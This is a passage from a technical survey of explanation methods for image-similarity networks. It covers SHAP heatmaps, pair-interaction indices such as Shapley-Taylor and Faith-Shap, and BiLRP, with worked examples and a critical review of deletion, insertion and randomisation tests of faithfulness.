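People also infer things that an explanation leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood what the explanations stated but struggled to recognise what they left unspecified. When a chart showed only how important each feature was, participants wrongly inferred whether the feature had raised or lowered the prediction. A red and blue heatmap shows that direction, but it doesn't show which property of a region mattered, and readers may infer one in the same way.

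*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns against assuming that similar cases get similar SHAP values, or that the values describe causes in the real world. A region's value can change because of what surrounds it, so a bag marked red in one retrieved image may not be in the next. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, disagreed about whether SHAP plots were useful. One said they made the model understandable, while two others thought they could be misleading.

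Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The study compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in what replaced the missing features, with no explanation. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence, with the odds of a higher confidence rating about 1.5 to 1.6 times those without an explanation. The study used tabular data, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that results may differ for images.

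Prabhakaran and colleagues tested explanations of images by masking 150 ImageNet pictures according to the maps from several methods and asking 43 participants to guess each object's class, over 976 trials. Participants were right 81.6% of the time with Partition SHAP, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's gradients. This test measures how well people recognise an object from the areas a map highlights, not whether the network relied on those areas.

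## Which part of one picture matches which part of the other

A heatmap shows which regions raised the similarity score, but not what each of them matched in the other picture. If a bag and a shoe are red on both heatmaps, the network may have matched bag to bag and shoe to shoe, as most readers will assume, or it may have responded to the brown leather that all four regions share. Telling these cases apart requires pair interactions, which assign a number to a region of one picture paired with a region of the other.

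### Two different matches with the same heatmap

The simplest example uses a plain dot product, a zero baseline and two regions in each picture. In the one-to-one case, x₁ and y₁ both have the vector (2, 0), while x₂ and y₂ both have (0, 2). In the all-to-all case, all four regions have the vector (1, 1). These are the dot products:

| | One-to-one: y₁ | One-to-one: y₂ | All-to-all: y₁ | All-to-all: y₂ |
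|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With joint masking, a region's Shapley value is half the sum of its row or column, which is 2 for every region in both cases. With one-sided masking, every region's value is 4. Every picture has the embedding (2, 2) and both scores are 8, so the embeddings don't distinguish the two cases either.

Hiding x₁ distinguishes the two cases. In the one-to-one case, y₁ then contributes nothing and y₂ still contributes 4. In the all-to-all case, both contributions fall from 4 to 2.

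Explaining which parts of two images match takes more than one number per feature. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a survey of text-similarity methods, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) argue that one number per feature is not enough to explain similarity at all, because the score multiplies the two embeddings and so never depends on a single feature alone. This is too strong for one-sided masking, where the query stays fixed and each region of the retrieved image can be rated by its effect on the score.

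### Harsanyi dividends

A Harsanyi dividend is the part of the score that a group of regions adds only when the whole group is visible. For two regions i and j it is

$$d(\{i,j\})=v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\emptyset)$$

For a larger group S, it is the score with only S visible minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside S:

$$d(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}d(T),\qquad d(\emptyset)=v(\emptyset)$$

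Hamilton and colleagues start their version with single regions and set d({i}) equal to v({i}), which is correct only if the baseline score is 0. Two identical grey pictures have a baseline score of 1, so the general version is safer. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives it as a single sum over all subsets of S, with alternating signs.

In both cases above, the dividend is 0 for a single region and for two regions of the same picture, because the other picture is empty and the score is 0. The regions x₁ and y₁ together have a dividend of 4 in the one-to-one case and 2 in the all-to-all case. Groups of three or four regions add nothing beyond the pairs inside them. The dividends are therefore the numbers in the table, and they sum to 8 in each case. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally between the two regions and adds up each region's halves, which gives the same values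 in both cases.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

For a real network, larger groups have dividends too, and two grids of 49 squares have 2⁹⁸ possible groups. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) condense them into numbers for single regions and pairs in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. To compute the index of regions i and j, shuffle the regions of both pictures and let T be the set of regions that come before both i and j. Then calculate

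$$\delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

This is how much more j adds to the score when i is visible than when i is hidden. The index is the average over all orders, which for n regions equals

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{\delta_{ij}v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

A single region gets only v({i}) − v(∅), its effect when everything else is hidden. All the single and pair indices together sum to v(N) − v(∅). Hamilton and colleagues write the same pair index in terms of dividends:

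$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{d(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}$$

Each group's dividend is thus shared equally among all the pairs in the group. In the two cases above, only pairs have dividends, so the indices are again the numbers in the table.

A region's Shapley value equals its single index plus half the sum of its pair indices, so one can compute the joint heatmap from the indices but not the indices from the heatmap.

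The index also finds the match that joint masking missed in the earlier example of two garments with a special button. The score was 1 when both pictures or neither showed the button, and −1 otherwise, so each button had a Shapley value of 0. Each button's own index is −2, but the index for the two buttons together is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Cosine similarity complicates the picture. If the scores that are undefined because one picture is empty count as 0, the same region vectors give these indices:

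| Regions | One-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ with y₁, or x₂ with y₂ | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| x₁ with y₂, or x₂ with y₁ | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| x₁ with x₂, or y₁ with y₂ | −0.17 | −0.50 |

Every region still has a Shapley value of 0.25 in both cases, and the pair interactions still distinguish the cases. But the interactions between the two pictures now add up to 1.33 in the one-to-one case and 2 in the all-to-all case, although the score is 1 in both. The last row makes up the difference. In the all-to-all case, once x₁ or x₂ is visible, the other adds nothing. A display that shows only matches between the pictures omits this redundancy, so the matches appear to contribute more than the whole score.

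### Estimating all the pairs at once

Sampling each pair separately is slow, so Hamilton and colleagues extend KernelSHAP's regression. They fit the scores of masked pictures with a constant, a number for each region and a number for each pair:

$$v(S)\approx\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}\phi_{ij}$$

The weight of a set S in the fit is

$$\Lambda(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\binom{|S|}{2}(n-|S|)}$$

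This formula divides by zero when S contains no regions, one region or all of them. Hamilton and colleagues give those sets a weight of 10⁸, which forces the fit to reproduce their scores almost exactly. The scores of the empty set and the single regions determine the single indices, and the score of the full set determines the total.

In Hamilton and colleagues' tests on small random networks with 15 inputs, the regression often needed only about a tenth as many evaluations as earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy. But for two pictures with 50 superpixels each, the regression has to estimate 5,051 numbers, and they used 20,000 samples, or about four per number. Their heatmaps for single regions used 100 samples per number, so the pair interactions are likely to be much noisier.

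The weights favour nearly empty pictures even more than KernelSHAP's do. If the software samples sets in proportion to these weights, 47% of the sets show two of the 100 superpixels, and 75% show five or fewer. In about half of the sets with two visible superpixels, both are in the same picture and the other picture is completely hidden.

### An exact formula for averaged features

For the simplest networks, no sampling is necessary. Proposition 5.1 in Hamilton and colleagues' paper covers a score that is the dot product of two averaged feature maps. Let a and b be the backgrounds that replace hidden positions in the query image x and the retrieved image y. The four terms of their formula combine into one product:

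$$\phi_{(h,w),(i,j)}=\frac{1}{H^2W^2}\,\bigl\langle x_{hw}-a_{hw},\;y_{ij}-b_{ij}\bigr\rangle$$

The proof resembles the one for the Search Activation Map, but it uses a separate two-player game for each pair of positions. The pair's index is therefore the score with both positions visible, minus the two scores with only one visible, plus the score with neither visible.

If the backgrounds are zero, the interaction is the dot product of the vectors at the two positions, divided by the number of pairs. Some computer-vision systems compute these dot products for all pairs of positions in a "correlation layer", for example to find corresponding points in two images. Hamilton and colleagues show that a correlation layer is also an exact explanation of a similarity score if the score is a plain dot product of the two images' average vectors.

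The same idea can be applied to vision transformers, which produce a vector for each patch. *One Layer Is Enough* (2025), a paper on image generation, takes patches from one animal photograph and matches each to the patch in another with the highest cosine similarity, using compressed features from DINOv2. It reports that corresponding parts of the animals still match reliably. This shows that the patch vectors are alike, but not that the match raised the similarity score for the whole pictures. Opitz and colleagues also warn that, in text, once a network's layers have mixed information between words, a match between two word vectors is not necessarily a match between the words themselves. The vector for a patch on an elephant's ear may likewise contain information about the rest of the elephant.

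### BiLRP, which reads the layers

The main alternative to masking works backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from one output and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) extend it to similarity scores in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. If f_m is coordinate m of an embedding with h coordinates, their method, BiLRP, computes

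$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,y)=\sum_{m=1}^{h}\mathrm{LRP}(f_m,x)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(f_m,y)$$

For each coordinate, LRP produces one map of the pixels in x that produced it and another map for y. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one map by every number in the other, which gives a table with one product for each pair. The tables for all the coordinates are then added together.

In the one-to-one case, x₁ and y₁ each contribute 2 to the first coordinate, so that pair gets 2 × 2 = 4, and x₂ and y₂ do the same for the second coordinate. In the all-to-all case, every region contributes 1 to each coordinate, so every pair gets 1 + 1 = 2. BiLRP reproduces both tables exactly. For deeper networks, it may differ from the Shapley-Taylor index.

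BiLRP doesn't mask pictures, so it needs no baseline and avoids unnatural inputs. It takes 2h backward calculations, two for each coordinate. For VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, Eberle and colleagues reduced this to 200 by randomly projecting the features onto 100 dimensions, compared with the 20,000 samples for pairs of superpixels above. But BiLRP requires access to the network's layers and a propagation rule for each type of layer.

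The method also has a conservation property, meaning that the numbers in the table add up to the score itself, not to the score minus a baseline score. Eberle and colleagues prove this for rectifier networks, in which each unit outputs zero if its input is negative, provided that the layers have no biases (added constant terms). Many trained networks do have them. The proof also concerns dot products. Dividing the table by the lengths of the two embeddings makes it add up to the cosine similarity, but this treats the lengths as fixed, as Stylianou and colleagues' maps do.

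To test BiLRP against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that takes two random sequences of six digits and counts the matches between them. They trained a small network with two hidden layers to reproduce the program's output, which it did almost perfectly. The correct explanation is a 6 × 6 table that marks the matching digits. They compared this table with the ones produced by four methods, and BiLRP's was the closest on average. A simpler gradient-based method also found the matches but added spurious negative values. Two cruder methods did much worse.

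This is good evidence that BiLRP can recover matches, but the test favoured it in two ways. The method has a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to positive connections. Eberle and colleagues examined how γ affected accuracy on this task and reported the comparison with a well-chosen value, 0.09. For VGG-16, they used values from 0 to 0.5 in different layers and had no known answer to check them against. They also assumed that two models with identical outputs should have identical explanations. Shapley values meet this condition automatically because they depend only on the scores, whereas BiLRP depends on the layers, so two networks that always give the same score can get different tables.

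Eberle and colleagues give a more realistic example, using two scanned tables of numbers from astronomy textbooks printed centuries ago. The tables had identical content, and the test compared VGG-16 with a network built to recognise pairs of neighbouring digits. BiLRP showed that the specialised network matched the same digits in both tables, even at different positions. VGG-16 did not distinguish between different pairs of digits, and part of its score came from the table borders. The contrast between the networks is close to that between one-to-one and all-to-all matching. Heatmaps could have highlighted the digits for both networks, even though only the specialised one was comparing the numbers.

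Integrated Jacobians are another method that uses the network's internals. They track the network's derivatives as the inputs change gradually from an uninformative reference to the real ones. For text, Opitz and colleagues describe an exact version, which requires adjusting and fine-tuning the model, and an approximate version for unmodified models. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies the method to CLIP to score each pair of a text token and an image patch.

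### Do pair interactions find the right partner?

The clearest test of pair interactions involves pictures and text. Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet pictures into one and paired it with a caption that named between one and four of the objects. Each word should have positive interactions with the patches that show its object and negative ones with the other patches. Their score is the share of the total interaction strength that has the correct sign, and random values score 0.25. These are the averages for CLIP over 500 inputs:

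| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The Shapley values do worse with each additional object, while FIxLIP's accuracy hardly changes. Much of this difference comes from the test's design. If the caption names all four objects, a good heatmap has to highlight all four pictures, even though only one matches any given word. Baniecki and colleagues therefore call the test a sanity check. It confirms that a heatmap can't show which word goes with which object, but a low score doesn't mean the Shapley values are inaccurate.

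XCLIP, a gradient-based method that covers only pairs of a text token and a patch, scores highest with two or more objects. It did poorly in another test, in which Baniecki and colleagues removed the most or least important parts of the input and recorded the change in similarity. This is probably because XCLIP leaves out the effects of single tokens and patches, as well as interactions within the picture or the caption. The cosine example above shows how large those interactions can be.

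Scores in the pointing game depend on the network as well as the explanation. With four objects, FIxLIP scored 0.89 on SigLIP-2, a newer model, and about 0.85 on CLIP. CLIP may confuse objects more often, in which case an accurate explanation should get a lower score.

The closest equivalent for two pictures is a test by Hamilton and colleagues. They took the outline of an object in one photograph, used the pair interactions to find the matching pixels in another, and hid everything except the object and its match. A higher remaining similarity means that the method found a better partner. They also measured how far the matching pixels overlapped with the true outline of the second object, where 1 is a perfect overlap. These results are for Pascal VOC:

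| Method | Similarity, DenseNet121 | Similarity, ResNet50 | Overlap, DenseNet121 | Overlap, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding squares over both pictures | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| KernelSHAP for pairs | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Formula from Proposition 5.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

KernelSHAP kept the similarity highest, although the differences were small. The exact formula matched the outlines slightly better, even though it isn't valid for these networks because they use cosine similarity. Hamilton and colleagues note that overlap with an outline doesn't directly measure the quality of an explanation.

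Their test did not include an ordinary heatmap, so it does not show how much the pair interactions add. A closer equivalent of the pointing game would use two collages with the same four objects in different positions, so that each quadrant has one correct partner. The Multi-CIFAR-10 collages that Roberts and colleagues used to compare baselines would be a convenient starting point.

### Too many pairs to estimate or display

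The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of regions. With 49 squares in each picture, there are 4,753 pairs, 2,401 of which contain one square from each picture. With 196 patches in each picture, there are 76,636 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues had 25,425 pairs for one picture with 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens.

With a fixed number of masks, the estimates get worse as the number of pairs grows. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) applied FIxLIP to medical pictures with captions of more than 30 words. They used 50,000 masks for over 70 tokens and patches, and for two of the examples the fit was so poor that adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalises extra terms, was below zero. Those 50,000 masks covered about 2,400 pairs, or around 20 masks per pair, which is five times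 as many as Hamilton and colleagues had for their superpixels. Grouping the words into fewer than 15 phrases improved the adjusted R² considerably, though some of that improvement is automatic because fewer terms mean a smaller penalty.

Grouping patches into larger regions would help with pictures too, but the matches would be coarser. Another option is to estimate interactions only for the most important regions. Baniecki and colleagues by default keep the 72 patches and tokens with the strongest individual values, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This filter can remove the regions that pair interactions are meant to reveal. The two buttons in the earlier example have Shapley values of 0, so the filter would discard them before measuring their interaction of 4. Keeping only pairs that join the two inputs avoids this risk but leaves out the interactions within each input.

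A table of 2,401 numbers can't be drawn as one heatmap. One option is to let the user select a region in one picture and colour each region of the other by its interaction with the selected one. Each map is easy to read, but a full explanation takes 49 maps for each picture. Hamilton and colleagues similarly transfer a selected area from one picture to the other.

Another option is to draw lines between the strongest pairs. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest line joins the token "doll" to an image patch containing the word "dollar", which a separate heatmap for each input would not have shown so clearly. But lines can make matches look more specific than they are. If the interactions in the all-to-all case were 2.1 for x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, and 1.9 for the other two pairs, drawing only the two strongest lines would produce the same picture as perfect one-to-one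 matching. Joining every patch to its most similar counterpart has the same problem, since every patch has one even when nothing matches. Showing the interactions just below the cutoff would make such cases visible.

### Effects that need three regions

Some effects involve more than two regions. Suppose the score rises by 0.6 only when the bag in the query image and both the body and the strap of the bag in the retrieved image are visible. No two of these regions have any effect without the third. An explanation limited to single regions and pairs has to put the 0.6 somewhere, and different indices put it in different places:

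| Index | Each region | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The older Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single regions and adds pair values, so its total is too high. Tsai and colleagues propose Faith-Shap, which chooses the single and pair values that best approximate the scores of all the sets while keeping the total correct. They object that the Shapley-Taylor index shifts higher-order effects onto the pairs and leaves too little information in the single values. Another concern for pictures is that a region's single Shapley-Taylor value depends on only two scores, one with everything hidden and the other with just that region visible.

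None of the three indices shows that the effect requires all three regions. Shapley-Taylor would give the same result if each pair independently added 0.2, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the heatmaps for the one-to-one and all-to-all cases. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that their pair values also include interactions among larger groups, and that extending the index to those groups reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer. For two grids of 49 squares, including groups of three would add 152,096 numbers.

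## Testing whether a heatmap describes the model

A faithful heatmap predicts what the network does when its input changes. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a network trained on ordinary photographs, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In most tests, they change the picture where the map has its highest values and record the effect on the score. In others, they change the network and check whether the map changes too.

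### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests, now standard, of heatmaps for image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the classifier's score after each step. If the map is good, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted these tests to replace the practice of comparing a map with an object's outline, which penalises a map for highlighting the road around a car even if the classifier partly uses the road to recognise cars.

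In the earlier example with two regions, the score was 0.9 with both visible, 0.7 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.2 with neither. Deleting A first takes the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.2, which gives an area of 0.425. Deleting B first gives an area of 0.625. The Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.15 rank A first, so they get the smaller area, which is the better result. Values of 0.36 and 0.34 would get the same result, because the test uses only the order of the regions.

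Plummer and colleagues adapted both tests to image similarity. They changed one picture in each pair, 1% of its pixels at a time, and rescaled each pair's scores to run from 0 to 1. On fashion photographs, the best method was Petsiuk and colleagues' RISE. It hides random sets of areas and gives each pixel the average score of the pictures in which it was visible. On a 100-point scale, RISE had an insertion score of 61.2 and a deletion score of 46.8, compared with 57.1 and 50.6 for a sliding square mask.

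The results also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred picture, because a classifier might mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. They add that starting from a blurred picture gives every method a higher score.

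A variant for face recognition counts how many pixels must change before the network reverses its decision. In *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023), this count fell as the explanation method used more random masks, and levelled off at around 1,000 masks. The test can therefore detect a map made from too few masks.

### Hamilton and colleagues' comparison

Hamilton and colleagues used a single-step deletion test. For each validation image in Pascal VOC, they chose an object class at random and found the most similar training image that contained the same class. They made a heatmap of the validation image, blurred the 30% of pixels with the highest values, and measured how far the cosine similarity fell. They tested four networks. DenseNet121, ResNet50 and VGG11 were trained with ImageNet labels, and MoCo v2 was trained on the same images without labels.

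Two of the rival methods work quite differently from SHAP. The sliding-window method moves a 20-pixel square across the picture in steps of 3 pixels and records how much the match suffers at each position. That takes roughly 5,000 model runs, about the same as the SHAP methods, but each run hides less than 1% of the picture. Grad-CAM doesn't hide anything. It uses the gradient of the score, meaning the rate at which the score changes when the network's internal values change. Livieris, Pintelas and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Image Similarity*, give the formula as

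$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Bigr)$$

y is the similarity score, Aᵏ is one channel of a convolutional layer's feature map, and Z is the number of positions in that channel. The weight αₖ is the channel's average gradient, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Livieris and colleagues get a second map, for dissimilarity, by replacing y with 1 − y. This reverses the sign of every weight, so the second map shows exactly what ReLU removed from the first. Hamilton and colleagues had applied Grad-CAM to image similarity two years earlier, although Livieris and colleagues believed they were the first to do so.

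These are the average falls in cosine similarity on Pascal VOC, where a larger fall is better:

| Method | MoCo v2 | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Sliding window | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Partition SHAP does best or ties for best on every network. KernelSHAP is at most 0.02 ahead of LIME and ties with it on two networks. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because a smaller fall for ResNet50 may just mean that blur affects its embeddings less. The pairs were also chosen using MoCo v2, so its scores probably started higher and could fall further.

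The table has no row for a random map. Blurring any 30% of a picture would lower the similarity somewhat, so it is unclear how much of the 0.30 is due to the map.

Another weakness of using a single cut-off is that the result can depend on how many regions are hidden. Suppose a dog's face and its collar are each enough to add 0.6 to the score, but both together add no more than one alone, while a ball always adds 0.25. The Shapley values are 0.3 for the face, 0.3 for the collar and 0.25 for the ball. Hiding either the face or the collar alone has no effect, whereas hiding the ball lowers the score by 0.25. A test that hides only the top-ranked region would therefore favour a map with the ball first, but a test that hides the top two would favour the Shapley ranking. A full deletion curve avoids relying on one cut-off.

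Hamilton and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other datasets and usually got a similar ranking. The exception is MoCo v2 on Stanford Online Products, a collection of photographs of goods for sale, where KernelSHAP's fall is only 0.18, compared with 0.30 for Partition SHAP and 0.27 for LIME. KernelSHAP equals or beats LIME in the other 16 combinations of dataset and network. Hamilton and colleagues don't explain the result. It could be a misprint or a failed run, since 0.28 would fit the pattern, or it could be a real weakness on product photographs. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out, which matters because this dataset is the closest to a shopping site's catalogue.

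### When the map and the test use the same blur

Hamilton and colleagues' SHAP methods replaced hidden regions with a copy of the picture blurred over 25 pixels. Their test then blurred the top-ranked pixels in the same way. LIME and the sliding window used the average colour instead, although elsewhere the paper describes the sliding window as black.

Testing a heatmap by blurring its top-ranked pixels could favour SHAP maps that use a blurred baseline. Suppose a network matches two bags mainly by their plain red leather and, to a lesser extent, by a small buckle. LIME replaces the leather with an average colour, which lowers the score a lot, so it ranks the leather first. Blurring plain red leather leaves it red, so SHAP ranks the buckle first. The SHAP map then does better on the test, even though LIME correctly ranked the leather first.

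KernelSHAP and LIME used the same kind of superpixels and the same number of model runs, and the gap between them in the table is small enough for the choice of baseline to explain all of it. But LIME also beat the sliding window and Grad-CAM on all four networks, without the advantage of a matching blur. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence for hiding many random sets of regions, but weak evidence for preferring Shapley values to LIME's.

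The circularity is even clearer in a test called infidelity, which compares the change that a map predicts with the change that actually occurs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the general definition. For hidden regions, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i-\bigl[v(N)-v(S)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The first term is the total value of the hidden regions, and the second is the fall in the score when they are hidden. If the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between these terms equals v(S) − v(∅) − Σφᵢ, with the sum taken over the visible regions. KernelSHAP minimises this same error. If a tester uses the same baseline and draws the sets S with KernelSHAP's weights, no map with the correct total can have a lower error than the exact Shapley values. This holds for any network and any baseline, however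 unsuitable.

Such a test can still reveal sampling error, since a map should at least predict the values of the game it was computed from. Testing the baseline requires a different kind of change to the image. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) acknowledges that every choice of perturbation biases the result, and treats its scores as valid only for its own protocol. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages deletion and insertion scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. Averaging is fairer than using a single replacement, but it can hide the fact that a method wins only when tested with its own baseline. Making a map with each of the three baselines and testing each map with all three would give nine results for each method, six of them with different baselines for making and testing the map. These results would show how much the ranking of methods depends on using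 the same baseline for both.

Tuning maps to do well on a test makes the problem worse. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines maps optimised only for the network's output. When these maps were applied to an all-black picture, ResNet50 predicted the target class 97.1% of the time, so the evidence came from the maps themselves. SHAP doesn't optimise its maps this way, but choosing the regions and the baseline by their deletion scores would be a mild version of the same thing.

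### What a correct total shows

Hamilton and colleagues also measured how far the sum of each method's values was from v(N) − v(∅). On Pascal VOC, the average discrepancy was 0.00 for both SHAP methods and between 0.10 and 0.27 for LIME. For Grad-CAM it ranged from 0.46 to 14.9, although a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. So Grad-CAM's values are not in the units of the score, and only their relative sizes can be informative.

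If a method should satisfy efficiency, a wrong total is a useful warning. The software may have left out a region, used two different baselines, or applied a formula to a network for which it isn't valid. A correct total is much weaker evidence that the individual values are right, because wrong values can have the same sum. For example, giving region A 0.15 and region B 0.55 also produces the required 0.7, but reverses the ranking.

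The same thing happens with real methods. On MoCo v2, Kernel SAM, which estimates Shapley values for positions in a feature map, produced a map with the exact total (a discrepancy of 0.00), while LIME's discrepancy was 0.10. But blurring Kernel SAM's top-ranked pixels lowered the similarity by 0.25, compared with 0.28 for LIME, so Kernel SAM was worse at finding the pixels that mattered in this test.

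### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new map with the original. A map that hardly changes can't be describing what the network learned. In a second test, they trained the network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

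Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the picture, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging a map by eye can be misleading.

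A user study by Plummer and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Participants saw three pictures and guessed which of two the network considered more similar to the third. On fashion photographs, 66.0% of guesses were correct without an explanation and 56.7% with RISE heatmaps, yet every participant who saw the heatmaps found them helpful. On animal photographs, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 53.8%. The study had 59 participants spread over seven versions, so these differences are uncertain, but participants' approval of the heatmaps was clearly a poor guide to how accurately they guessed.

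Later papers questioned the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise does extremely well on the test, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues hid parts of the picture, Guided Backpropagation outperformed plain gradients. They advise against using the randomisation test to rank methods, though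 they accept that a good map should depend on the weights.

SHAP should normally pass a test that randomises the model's weights, because exact Shapley values depend only on the scores of masked pictures, and random weights usually change how those scores respond to each region. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that the output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on which superpixels were visible, so KernelSHAP and LIME produced uniform maps. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which proposes a faster way to compute Shapley-based maps, found that all the methods it compared passed on a small network. Passing does not show whether the baseline or the regions were a good choice, since those stay the same when the weights change.

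An image-similarity network with random weights may give almost every picture the same embedding, so all the Shapley values are close to zero. An automatic colour scale could then exaggerate these small values and make the heatmap seem unchanged when it should look blank. Comparing the values directly avoids this problem. The test with shuffled labels has no direct equivalent for a network such as MoCo v2, which was trained without labels.

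### Recent tests on faces and handwriting

*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) includes random maps, which Hamilton and colleagues' table lacks. It applies three kinds of map to the same face-recognition network, ArcFace. xSSAB is a fast gradient method, and xFace is slower, taking about a minute per explanation. LFW is a standard set of face photographs, and CFP-FP pairs frontal views with profiles.

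| Map | Insertion, LFW | Deletion, LFW | Insertion, CFP-FP | Deletion, CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| xSSAB | 0.660 | 0.481 | 0.588 | 0.476 |
| xFace | 0.787 | 0.282 | 0.805 | 0.262 |

xSSAB clearly beats random maps on deletion, where lower is better, but on insertion it is no better than random, and slightly worse on CFP-FP. The conclusion therefore depends on which test is used. The paper's own network, which produces its explanation as part of the score, gets 0.822 and 0.199 on LFW. These scores come from a different network than xFace's, so they don't show that the paper's maps are more accurate.

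*FAME* (2026) also tests face verification, but tracks the share of correct decisions instead of the similarity score. It changes one face, leaves the other whole and keeps the original decision threshold. On pairs of frontal faces with the largest network, CorrRISE, which covers the faces with random black patches, had the best insertion score of five methods (96.81) and the worst deletion score (86.46). On a set of faces with neutral expressions, four of the five methods had identical deletion scores of 50.60. Counting decisions may contribute to these ties, because a change in similarity only affects the result if it moves the score across the threshold.

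Tests on classifiers also do little to separate explanation methods. Faithfulness correlation measures whether altering regions with higher values changes the model's output more. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that this measure hardly distinguished between them.

*Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) tests heatmaps on handwriting by removing ink from the retrieved image, leaving white paper, and comparing the result with removing ink at random. White gaps are normal on a written page, so this should distort the embedding less than grey squares on a photograph. Half-erased letters are still unusual, but the random comparison helps to separate their effect from the effect of using the map to choose which ink to remove.

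### Tests with a known answer

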